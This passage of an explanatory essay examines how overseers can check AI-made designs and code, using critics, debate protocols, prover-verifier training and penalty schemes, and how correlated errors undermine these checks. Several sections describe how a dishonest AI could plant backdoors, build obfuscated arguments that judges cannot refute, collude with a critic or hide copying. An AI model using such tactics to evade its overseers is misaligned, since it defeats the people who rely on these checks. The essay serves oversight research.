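For the compression routine, the overseer would look for signs that the AI was recalling code rather than working it out. Such signs, like Anthropic's evidence about the DNA repeats, could make copying seem more or less likely, but the overseer would still have to find the other project to confirm it. A model may also recall ordinary code that nobody owns.

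The probe for bad welds has the same weakness as the reporter. If its training examples are welds that engineers recognised as wrong, it may learn to detect what looks wrong to an engineer and miss the bad welds that look right, which are the ones it is needed for. The developer can test for this by holding out some welds that passed review but later failed in a fatigue laboratory, then checking whether the probe flags them.

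Finding nothing suspicious in the activations is much weaker evidence that a design is sound than a confirmed hint is that it is flawed. The AI may represent the flaw in a way the tool can't detect, or the relevant knowledge may have stayed in the training process and never entered the model. Whichever tool it used, the AuditBench agent missed the hidden behaviour in at least 40% of its investigations, although every model had one. An overseer who finds nothing should still recalculate the joints that carry the most load.

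Most buyers can't do this themselves, because developers of commercial models rarely release the parameters. They would have to ask the developer to run the tools, as they would for a search of the training data. They would also have to find out which known flaws those tools had caught in similar work.

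## Setting other AI systems to find the flaws

An overseer who can't examine the AI's internals can still give the finished work to a *critic*, another AI system tasked with finding its flaws. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which ChatGPT had to write a function that opens files only inside a folder called /safedir. Its code checked whether the file's full path started with "/safedir". A critic pointed out that a folder with a similar name would also pass. The overseer can confirm this in a minute by trying to open a file in a folder called /safedir2, although they might have read the code several times without noticing the flaw.

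A critic is most useful when a flaw is hard to find but easy to confirm. Most flaws that can be seen in the artifact with enough effort are of this kind. For example, if a critic says that joint 1,412 is in the wrong category, the engineer can check one joint instead of 2,000. A secret leaked by a program is also hard to find but easy to confirm, because the critic can supply the two runs that expose the leak.

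Backdoors and copying are also easy to confirm once someone supplies the trigger or the source, but a critic may be no better than the overseer at finding either. It would need some of the author's information to find the trigger, or a clue in the layout such as a circuit that compares the input with a fixed number. It can report copying only if it knows the source or can find it.

Some criticisms, such as an objection to an unfamiliar way of damping wind vibrations, may be as hard to judge as the design itself.

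### Flaws that a model recognises but doesn't explain

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, tested whether model-written criticisms help people find flaws in summaries. They asked reviewers to write as many criticisms of each summary as they could, with no time limit. In half the reviews, reviewers also received eight criticisms written by a model, and could use, edit or ignore them. Some summaries were deliberately misleading, and their writers later checked whether reviewers had found the intended flaw.

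| | Without the critic | With the critic |
|---|---|---|
| Intended flaws found in misleading summaries | 27% | 45% |
| Valid criticisms per misleading summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Share of those criticisms that were valid | 73% | 71% |
| Model-written summaries in which reviewers found any fault | 54% | 78% |

The reviewers found more flaws without accepting many more bad criticisms. They still missed over half of the intended flaws, in texts that a person could read in about ten minutes.

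Saunders and colleagues also tested whether a model's criticisms include every flaw it can recognise. They had a model write two answers to the same question and chose between them in two ways. One used the model's estimate of how likely each answer was to contain a flaw. The other used the model's valid written criticisms. If choosing by the estimates gives better answers than choosing by the criticisms, the model seems to recognise flaws that it doesn't explain.

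This was the result for summaries and a logic puzzle, but the criticisms did better for addition and reading-comprehension questions. The gap for summaries stayed about the same size in larger models. However, a model might give a summary a bad score because the style resembles a careless writer's, without detecting any particular flaw.

These models are old, and the researchers had trained them only to imitate human examples. An overseer can still use the distinction by asking a critic to list a design's flaws and to estimate the probability that it has any. If the critic gives a bridge design a 60% chance of containing a serious defect but can't name one, the engineer has a reason to recalculate more joints.

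### Real bugs and invented ones

McAleese and colleagues trained their critic, CriticGPT, by rewarding it for criticisms that people rated highly. To get code with known bugs, they paid programmers to insert subtle ones into ChatGPT's answers and explain each bug. The programmers also checked that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, which made the bugs harder to find.

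Other programmers from the same group then reviewed the code. They had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each example. Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than the programmers did. The researchers thought this was mainly because the programmers wrote shorter reviews, and partly because they didn't know some of the software libraries involved. The researchers acknowledged that better reviewers surely exist.

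Inserted bugs resemble most of CriticGPT's training data, so tests that use them may overstate how well it performs. Raters preferred its reviews to human ones more than 80% of the time on inserted bugs, but 63% of the time on errors ChatGPT had made on its own.

The critics also reported bugs that didn't exist, far more often than people did. A longer review is more likely to include the real bug, but also more likely to include a false one. The researchers could adjust the length of the critic's reviews, but they didn't know which setting was best. When programmers started from CriticGPT's review and deleted or added comments, the edited reviews caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and contained fewer false ones.

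An overseer judging one codebase can usually test a reported bug, so a false alarm wastes some time. In training, a false alarm that nobody checks lowers the reward for good code, and the model may learn to avoid whatever the critic wrongly flags.

CriticGPT also reviewed ChatGPT answers that a first rater had called "flawless". When it reported a problem, a second rater who saw its review agreed in 24% of cases that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. Without a review, second raters lowered the rating by that much for only 6% of "flawless" answers. Part of the difference arises because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged.

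The code in these tests was short, and the critics belonged to the GPT-4 family, so current critics may find much more. But at least 19 faults got past the copies of Claude that reviewed the port of Bun. Nobody counted how many faults those copies caught, so their detection rate is unknown.

### Narrowing a dispute to one gate

If the AI that made a design disputes a criticism of it, the overseer may be unable to tell which system is right. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed letting two AI systems, each rewarded for winning, argue in short statements until a person can judge between them.

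Suppose the requirement is that no program on a chip can read another program's memory. The designer claims the layout satisfies this and divides the claim into ten smaller ones, each about one block of the chip. The critic disputes the claim about the multiplier, because a wire runs from the multiplier to the circuit that protects memory. The designer says the wire only signals that a multiplication has finished. The critic points to a gate where that signal can switch the protection off. The judge checks what that gate does and which wires lead into it, without having to understand the rest of the chip.

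If each claim divides into ten smaller ones, nine rounds can narrow a billion components to one. The critic wins by choosing a false claim in each round, but it has none to choose if the layout is sound and the designer argues well. For code, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* describes a dispute that narrows to which version of a library is installed, a fact the judge can look up.

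Irving and colleagues also used complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory they require. A judge working alone can settle problems in the class NP, where a correct "yes" has a proof that someone can check quickly, such as a completed Sudoku. With perfect debaters, the same judge can settle problems in PSPACE, which a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE is thought to be much larger than NP. It includes questions such as whether the first player can force a win in certain board games, where a written proof might have to cover an enormous number of possible replies.

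In a small experiment, the judge was a program that had to recognise a handwritten digit from four of its pixels. Its accuracy rose from 48.2% to 85.2% when two AI agents competed to convince it. The pixels can't be false, so the experiment doesn't test what happens when a debater makes a misleading argument.

### When neither side can find the error

The PSPACE result assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano ran debates between people and found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to find.

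They illustrate this with RSA-2048, a published number of 617 digits. A quick test proves that it isn't prime, but nobody has published its factors. A dishonest debater picks a number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but would have to do much of the work of factoring the number to say which.

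A chip designer could do the same by dividing the claim about memory protection by input instead of by block. It could make one claim that no input sequence starting with 0 switches off the protection, and another that no sequence starting with 1 does. Suppose the critic can recognise layouts with backdoors but doesn't know which sequence triggers this one. It has to guess which half to dispute, then which quarter, and so on. After 128 rounds the judge tests a single sequence, and the chip almost certainly behaves properly on it. The critic can't argue about the wires instead, because in this form of debate the designer decides how to divide the claim.

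The judge can't reject every argument of this kind, because an honest argument can look the same. It may have a million correct steps while a dishonest critic insists that there must be an error somewhere. In both cases, any step the judge checks will probably be correct. Barnes and Christiano concede that the RSA-2048 trick would be easy to recognise and ban. But they could construct similar arguments for all the physics questions they had been using, and saw no easy way to distinguish these from honest ones.

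They concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if checking random steps would probably reveal an error whenever the conclusion is false. A few checks are enough if the conclusion can be false only when many steps are wrong, but they will almost certainly miss a single wrong step in a million, even if that step makes the conclusion false.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes debates that an honest system can win with a manageable amount of computing, even against an opponent that uses far more. But the debaters have to write out the whole argument. For a codebase, that would mean documenting why every piece works in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance.

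*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* proposes a debate between two AI systems that is meant to avoid this problem. The *prover* divides the claim into smaller ones, and the *estimator* gives each a probability of being true. The prover must then pick a probability it thinks is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. Its reward depends on how wrong that probability turns out to be.

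Suppose one of ten claims is false and neither system knows which. The estimator gives each claim a 10% chance of being false. Whichever claim the prover chooses is probably true, so the estimator is off by only 0.1. If the prover does the same in the next round, the error falls to 0.01. The prover therefore gains very little from hiding the false claim where neither system can find it.

The paper proves that the estimator, with computing power comparable to the prover's, can win on average against false arguments. An honest prover can also win, provided it can answer all the smaller claims correctly and its argument is *stable*. In a stable argument, small errors have a limited effect on the conclusion. If each smaller claim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion's probability of being wrong is at most ρ × ε, for some modest number ρ.

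For example, if two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, we can conclude that most studies do. Overturning a quarter of the favourable studies would remove the majority, so ρ is 4. The claim that all ten blocks of a chip are free of backdoors is much less stable. If each block has a 1% chance of containing one, the whole chip can have a 10% chance, so ρ is 10, the highest value possible with ten claims. The protocol saves a lot of work only when ρ is far below the number of claims, so it may not help much in checking that a chip has no backdoors. It is better suited to a conclusion that rests on many overlapping measurements, such as one about a bridge.

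The protocol rejects true arguments that are unstable, so a sound chip can lose the debate. An earlier version of the paper defined stability in a way that made its main theorem wrong, and the July 2026 revision corrected this. The theorem also doesn't show that real models would learn the winning strategies. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) explores protocols with one prover and no opponent.

### Training for work that is easier to check

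A developer can also train an AI to produce work that a weaker system can judge. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained a small model, the *verifier*, to predict whether a solution is correct. They rewarded a larger "helpful" model for correct solutions that the verifier accepted, and a "sneaky" one for incorrect solutions that fooled it. They then retrained the verifier and repeated the process.

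The verifier became harder to fool, and the helpful model's solutions became more accurate. People with limited time also became better at judging those solutions, although the training had used the small verifier, not human reviewers. By contrast, when Wen and colleagues trained a model on a fixed imitation of human approval, reviewers made more mistakes.

However, people became worse at judging the sneaky model's solutions. The training that makes honest work clearer also produces a model that is better at misleading people, so an overseer has to know which model produced the work. The method also needs correct answers to train the verifier. A developer may have these answers for short programs but not for new bridge designs.

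### How far ahead of its critic an AI can be

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how oversight gets harder as the AI becomes more capable than its overseer. They used Elo scores, which chess players use to predict who will win. If the AI has a score of H and the overseer has a score of G, the overseer's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

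With equal scores this is 50%, and with a score 400 points lower it is 1/11, or about 9%.

In one of four games run by Engels and colleagues, an AI had to put a backdoor into one of 225 short Python programs. The altered program had to pass its original tests but give a wrong answer on an input the AI chose. Another model judged the program five times, and the majority verdict counted. Each model got one score for hiding backdoors and another for finding them. The researchers then fitted lines relating these scores to the model's general ability, measured by how often people preferred its answers on a public website.

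Both scores rose with general ability, but the score for hiding backdoors rose faster. The researchers estimated from the fitted lines that oversight would succeed only 10.0% of the time if the AI was 400 points ahead in general ability. This estimate allows for intermediate steps, in which an overseer checks a slightly stronger model that then checks a stronger one. Every step has to succeed, so two steps that each work 70% of the time both succeed only 49% of the time.

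The 10.0% is an extrapolation, since the strongest and weakest models tested were only 274 points apart. It also assumes that the lines stay straight. They may not, because the stronger models did better only by producing more working backdoors. Their working backdoors were no more likely to escape detection. A model that already builds a working backdoor almost every time can gain little more this way, though a much stronger one might also learn to hide them better.

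The test backdoors were often obvious to people, whereas real ones can be spread across several files. The rules also didn't penalize the overseer for false alarms, so a model that called every program suspicious would have won every time. For these reasons, the 10.0% isn't a sound estimate of the detection rate in a real codebase. The more useful finding is that a critic's advantage can disappear as both systems improve, so its results against last year's AI may not apply to this year's.

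### Critics that share the author's mistakes

An AI critic as capable as the AI that made a design can still miss its flaws if both make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but with 15 models answering each multiple-choice question, some of those answers could be lucky guesses.

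An overseer who only counts votes would miss correct answers that only a minority of critics gave. If one critic objects to a weld and gives a reason, the engineer should check the weld even if 14 others approved it.

*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) looked at 37 models on more than 12,000 questions and found 160 that every model got wrong. Some of these questions may be very hard or have errors in the answer key. But each had nine wrong options, and on one question all 37 models chose the same one, while on six others 36 did. This would almost never happen if the models chose among the wrong options at random.

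Using a critic from another company doesn't guarantee that its errors will be independent of the designing model's. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found a Google model and a Writer model that gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no public link between the two. Models with shared characteristics tended to agree more on their errors, and so did more accurate models. An overseer who replaces a weak critic with a strong one may therefore catch more flaws overall, while the flaws the critic still misses overlap more with those the designing model missed.

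These studies used questions with fixed answers, so they don't measure how often two models miss the same bug in a codebase. Still, the more the models' errors overlap, the less a second approval is worth, so the overseer has reason to test critics on flaws the author is known to have missed.

A critic related to the author is more likely to know what the author knows. Saunders and colleagues trained the same model both to write answers and to criticise them, so that the critic would know about any mistake the author knew about. This addresses Christiano's original worry that the overseer lacks the AI's information. If the AI copied a compression routine from its training data, a critic trained on the same data is more likely to recognise the source. But if the AI chose the wrong weld category because of a common error in that data, the critic will probably make the same choice.

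A critic related to the design's author may also share its reason for hiding deliberate flaws. Engels and colleagues warn that two debaters might cooperate to deceive the judge instead of exposing each other. An overseer with two critics could use a copy of the author to look for things the author knows, and a model with different training data to look for the author's mistakes. Approval from the copy is weak evidence, but the overseer can check any flaw it reports just as they would check one reported by an unrelated model.

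## Deciding whether to accept when the checks are incomplete

A bridge design may still have a flaw even if it passes its tests, an engineer approves it and a critic finds no problems. The overseer still has to decide whether the contractor should build it. To decide, they need to estimate how likely a flawed design is to pass every check.

### What three passes are worth

Suppose 5% of an AI's designs are flawed. The overseer has three checks, each of which misses 20% of flaws and never raises a false alarm. If m is the share of flaws that get past all three, the chance that a design is flawed after passing them is

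0.05 × m / (0.95 + 0.05 × m)

If the three checks miss flaws independently, m is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, and the chance that an approved design is flawed is about 0.04%, or about four in 10,000. If all three miss the same flaws, m is 0.2 and the chance is about 1%, or about 104 in 10,000, the same as after a single check.

Real checks usually fall in between. Suppose one flaw in ten is invisible to all three checks, and each check independently misses one in nine of the rest. Each still misses 20% overall, but a design that passes all three now has a 0.53% chance of being flawed. A fourth check of the same kind would lower this only to 0.52%. A much worse check, which misses half of all flaws but does so independently of the others, would lower it to 0.27%. The overseer may therefore gain more from adding a different kind of check than from adding a better one.

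An average miss rate can also hide a kind of flaw that none of the checks can find. Suppose 4% of codebases have a defect and another 1% contain copied code. The overseer runs three independent sets of tests, each missing 20% of the defects and all of the copying. A codebase that passes has about a 1.1% chance of being flawed. Nearly all of that is the chance of copying, so more tests like these would barely reduce it.

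How much checking is enough depends on what a mistake would cost. If a bridge failure would cost £100 million, including the harm to people, a 0.04% chance of failure is an expected loss of £40,000. A 1% chance is an expected loss of £1 million. A further check costing £200,000 isn't worth buying at the lower risk, but at the higher risk it is worth buying if it would catch more than about a fifth of the remaining flaws.

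### Twenty-seven programs that failed together

Programmers once hoped that if several teams each wrote the same program, their versions would fail independently. In *N-version programming*, each team works from the same specification, and a computer runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. If three versions each fail on one input in 1,000, and fail independently, two or more will fail together on about three inputs in a million.

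Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other, and each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million further tests and compared the answers with those of another, extensively tested version.

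Six programs never failed, and each of the others was right more than 99% of the time. Two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of the million tests, compared with about 127 expected from their individual failure rates if they had failed independently. On two of those tests, eight programs failed at once.

Some of the programmers had independently made the same mistake. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot about 180. Programs from different universities shared failures, and the program by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with others.

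The programs were short (327 to 1,004 lines) and all did the same job, so the tenfold excess may not apply elsewhere. Knight and Leveson concluded that extra versions may help less than the theory predicts, not that they are useless.

This matters again because AI has made extra versions easy to produce. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have started experimenting with many AI-written versions of one program. But versions written by a single model have much more in common than the students' programs did, and even models from different companies often make the same errors.

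### Evidence that shares an assumption

AI-written research can have the same problem. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues consider a developer that uses AI agents to investigate whether its next model is safe. The agents write ten papers, each with some evidence that the model isn't secretly pursuing a goal of its own. Together the papers look convincing, but all ten may rely on the same mistaken theory of how such models behave.

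Suppose each paper has an even chance of exposing a model with a secret goal. Ten independent papers would all fail to expose it about once in 1,000 times. But if the papers all rely on the same theory, there is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong, and a wrong theory makes every paper come out favourably, they would all fail to expose it at least 10% of the time.

Bowkis and colleagues expect more of this overlap when AI does the research, because copies of an agent share parameters and training data. Human reviewers also share biases, and training an AI on their approval tends to leave the errors they are least likely to catch. Bowkis and colleagues argue for these claims but don't measure the effects, though Wen and colleagues' experiments with human reviewers support the claim about training on approval.

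Overlap can be hard to see even for someone who looks for it. Bowkis and colleagues point out that several papers can depend on one another even when no two of them do, and the same can happen with checks. Suppose there are four equally common kinds of flaw, a, b, c and d. One check misses a and b, a second misses a and c, and a third misses a and d. Each check misses half of all flaws, and any two together miss a quarter, as two independent checks would. But all three together also miss a quarter, twice as many as three independent checks would.

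The overseer can estimate how much the checks' misses overlap by planting flaws and counting how many get past every check. In the example with three checks that each miss 20% of flaws, about 1 in 100 planted flaws would get through if the misses were independent, and 20 in 100 would if all three checks missed the same flaws. The count is useful only if the planted flaws resemble real ones.

Counting test results becomes impractical when failures must be extremely rare. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments can't justify assuming that programs fail independently when software has to be this reliable. If two programs each fail on one input in 100,000, and their failures are independent, both would fail on the same input once in ten billion inputs. By the rule of three, confirming a rate that low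 would take about 30 billion tests without a shared failure.

### Deterring what the checks rarely catch

A developer may be able to reduce the share of flawed work below the 5% used at the start of the calculation by punishing the copying it catches, because an AI that expects to lose by copying will copy less often. Saunders's scheme aims to do this by making penalties larger when detection is rarer. He calls it "improbable oversight" and bases it on a principle from the philosopher Jeremy Bentham.

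In the earlier copying example, a concealed copy scored 0.2 more than original work. If the overseer catches such copying once in 1,000 times, a penalty of P lowers the AI's average score by P/1,000, so the penalty must exceed about 200 to make copying score worse than original work.

A reader of Saunders's proposal raised the difficulty already seen in the oracle model, that training may never apply so rare a penalty. If the AI copied 500 times during training, the overseer would have about a 61% chance of never catching it, and the AI would learn that copying pays. The reader estimated the number of examples an AI needs to learn the average reward for an action as

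Var(R) / ε²

where Var(R) is the variance of the reward and ε is the acceptable error. With a penalty of 300, the variance is about 90, so learning the average to within 0.1 takes about 9,000 copies. If the overseer caught one copy in a billion, and the penalty rose to match, it would take about nine billion.

Saunders expected a capable AI to calculate the penalty itself, but he also suggested showing it prepared examples of plagiarism with their penalties. The reader replied that the AI might then learn to expect a penalty only for the methods in those examples, and not, for instance, for a new way of hiding a message in a picture.

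The overseer also has to know the detection rate. If they set a penalty of 300 because they believe they catch one copy in 1,000, but they actually catch one in 10,000, the average penalty for copying is only 0.03, and copying still benefits the AI. Saunders suggested using a cautiously low estimate of the rate, which makes the penalty larger. But a large penalty also makes false alarms more harmful. If the overseer wrongly condemns one original routine in 1,000, an honest AI loses 0.3 on average with a penalty of 300, more than it could have gained by copying.

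Another objection was that an AI trying to avoid such a mistake might plagiarize as obviously as possible, because easily detected copying carries a smaller penalty. One reply was that the overseer would at least notice this, and that the AI would do better still by producing nothing.

A larger penalty also gives the AI more reason to hide its copying. Sanchirico's *Detection Avoidance* criticises theories of law enforcement for largely ignoring what offenders do to avoid getting caught. With a penalty of 300, an AI that halves its chance of detection from one in 1,000 cuts its expected penalty by 0.15, nearly as much as it gains from copying. *Black Sheep or Scapegoats* (Buechel and Muehlheusser, 2016) presents a mathematical model in which a higher punishment can even weaken deterrence by lowering how much monitoring can be enforced. The model concerns monitors whose effort may be hard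 to judge from the results. For example, if nobody copies, an inspector who checks nothing will report no copies, and so will one who checks everything.

A firm buying a codebase can instead put a penalty in its contract with the supplier. Unlike a model in training, the supplier's managers can understand a penalty they have never paid. But a company can't lose more than it has, so the firm may be unable to collect a penalty large enough to offset a tiny chance of detection.

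### Choices short of acceptance

An overseer who still has doubts about a design can ask for a simpler one, limit how the original is used, add safeguards, introduce it in stages or reject it. This table gives an example of each choice and its main drawback.

| Choice | Bridge | Chip | Codebase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simpler artifact | Standard bolted joints in place of unusual welds; more steel | Circuit blocks the overseer already trusts; a slower or larger chip | A well-known compression library; perhaps larger files |
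| Limited use | A weight limit; longer routes for heavy lorries | Only computers that run one customer's programs; a smaller market | No network access or confidential files; fewer features |
| Independent safeguards | Extra members that hold up the deck if a joint fails; more steel and more inspections | A second chip of a different design, and a circuit that stops both if they disagree; at least twice the hardware | A separate program that blocks unexpected connections; maintenance and false alarms |
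| Staged deployment | Light traffic first; a delay to full use | A small batch first; months of delay and another production run | A few users first; two versions to support |
| Rejection | A conventional design; another design fee and perhaps a costlier bridge | An existing chip; the loss of any gain in speed | A rewrite by people or another AI; time and wages |

A simpler artifact can make the checks more effective. For AI-written research, Bowkis and colleagues propose that an agent condense a large body of work into a few new pieces that people can check. Another agent would then try to predict the original conclusions from these pieces, and its success would measure how much information they kept. Asking an agent to select a few existing papers would also reduce the reading, but the overseer would have to trust its selection.

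Limiting use can protect people from a flaw nobody has found. By the cube rule for fatigue, halving a weld's stress range makes it last about eight times as long. If lorry drivers obeyed a weight limit that halved the stress range, the bad weld would last about 125 years instead of 16. The engineer wouldn't have to know which weld was bad, but the client would have paid for a bridge that heavy lorries can't use.

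A safeguard can work without anyone knowing which part is wrong, as long as there is a safe way to stop. Knight and Leveson describe two programs that controlled the wing flaps of the Airbus A310. If their outputs differed by too much for too long, the system disconnected, and the crew could land using backup procedures. On a Swedish railway, a disagreement between two programs turned the signals red. But redundant parts can share a weakness. Knight and Leveson also mention an aircraft that crashed because one kind of vibration affected all three parts of a system triplicated for safety.

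Staged deployment reveals only flaws that show up early. A fault that affects one user in 10,000 has about a 10% chance of appearing among the first 1,000 users. Someone who knows the trigger for a backdoor in a chip can wait to use it until every customer has the chip, and a bad weld may show no crack for years.

None of this makes copied code lawful to use. A trial release of the compression routine to ten customers is still a commercial use that its licence forbids. The client can replace the routine or, if the owner is known, ask them for a different licence. The client could also make the supplier promise to pay any claim, which would cover some of the cost of copying but wouldn't give the client the right to use the code.

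### Who answers for the decision

In the United States, state boards license professional engineers, who put their seal on plans they take responsibility for. Boards have mostly applied this existing duty to work done with AI. For example, guidance from the Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors allows licensees to use AI as a tool but holds them responsible for any work they sign and seal.

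The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) considered what that responsibility requires in an ethics opinion, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*. In its hypothetical case, an engineer uses AI to draft plans for groundwater infrastructure, reviews them cursorily and seals them. The client then finds misaligned dimensions and missing safety features. NSPE's ethics board did not object to using AI for the drafting, but found that the engineer had failed to keep "responsible charge" of the work.

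NSPE defines responsible charge as active engagement in the engineering "from conception to completion". Reviewing drawings after someone else has prepared them isn't enough. By this definition, an engineer who receives a finished bridge design from an AI can't properly seal it based on inspection alone, however careful. The opinion found no general duty to tell the client about the AI, but recommended that engineers consider doing so when AI plays a significant part.

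North Carolina's licensing board is stricter in its *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services* (2025). Engineers must supervise the work in progress, keep detailed records and be able to reproduce the AI's output without using AI. This last requirement would rule out some sound designs, as would Wei Dai's proposal to reject whatever the overseer can't understand. Flaws could also still go unnoticed, because an engineer who can recalculate a weld may not do so.

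In 2025, NCEES, the national council of the state licensing boards, adopted a position statement that requires independent checks before anyone uses an AI's output. The Idaho Board of Professional Engineers and Professional Land Surveyors' *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying* (2026) passed the statement on to engineers but noted that it was not part of Idaho's law or rules. The statement doesn't specify how many checks are enough or how different they must be. The peer review of the Miami footbridge shows that a second signature doesn't mean a design has been checked enough.

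Regulators are still working out the rules. In *Regulation in the AI Era* (2025), Raybon, the executive director of Florida's engineering board, asked whether an engineer can truly "review and approve" what an algorithm produced. A New Jersey bill would require a model policy on generative AI for the state's licensed professions, but neither chamber had passed it as of Mondaq's *One AI Policy, Dozens Of Professions* (2026). Insurers may ask for evidence sooner. Legal 500's guide for architects, *Reasonable Control* (2026), warns that a firm may have to explain to its insurer how it checks AI-assisted work.

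An engineer who can answer for only part of a design doesn't have to certify all of it. Under Colorado's rules, published by Justia, an engineer asked to certify something outside their competence or responsible charge must narrow the certification or decline to sign. For example, an engineer might certify a bridge's steelwork but not its computer-controlled dampers. The client would then have to find someone qualified to take responsibility for the dampers or build the bridge without them.

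Most American chip designers and programmers work without an engineering licence, so usually nobody seals a chip layout or a codebase. Responsibility depends on contracts, company procedures and general law. A buyer can still require the supplier to name the person who approved the work and list the checks that person relied on.
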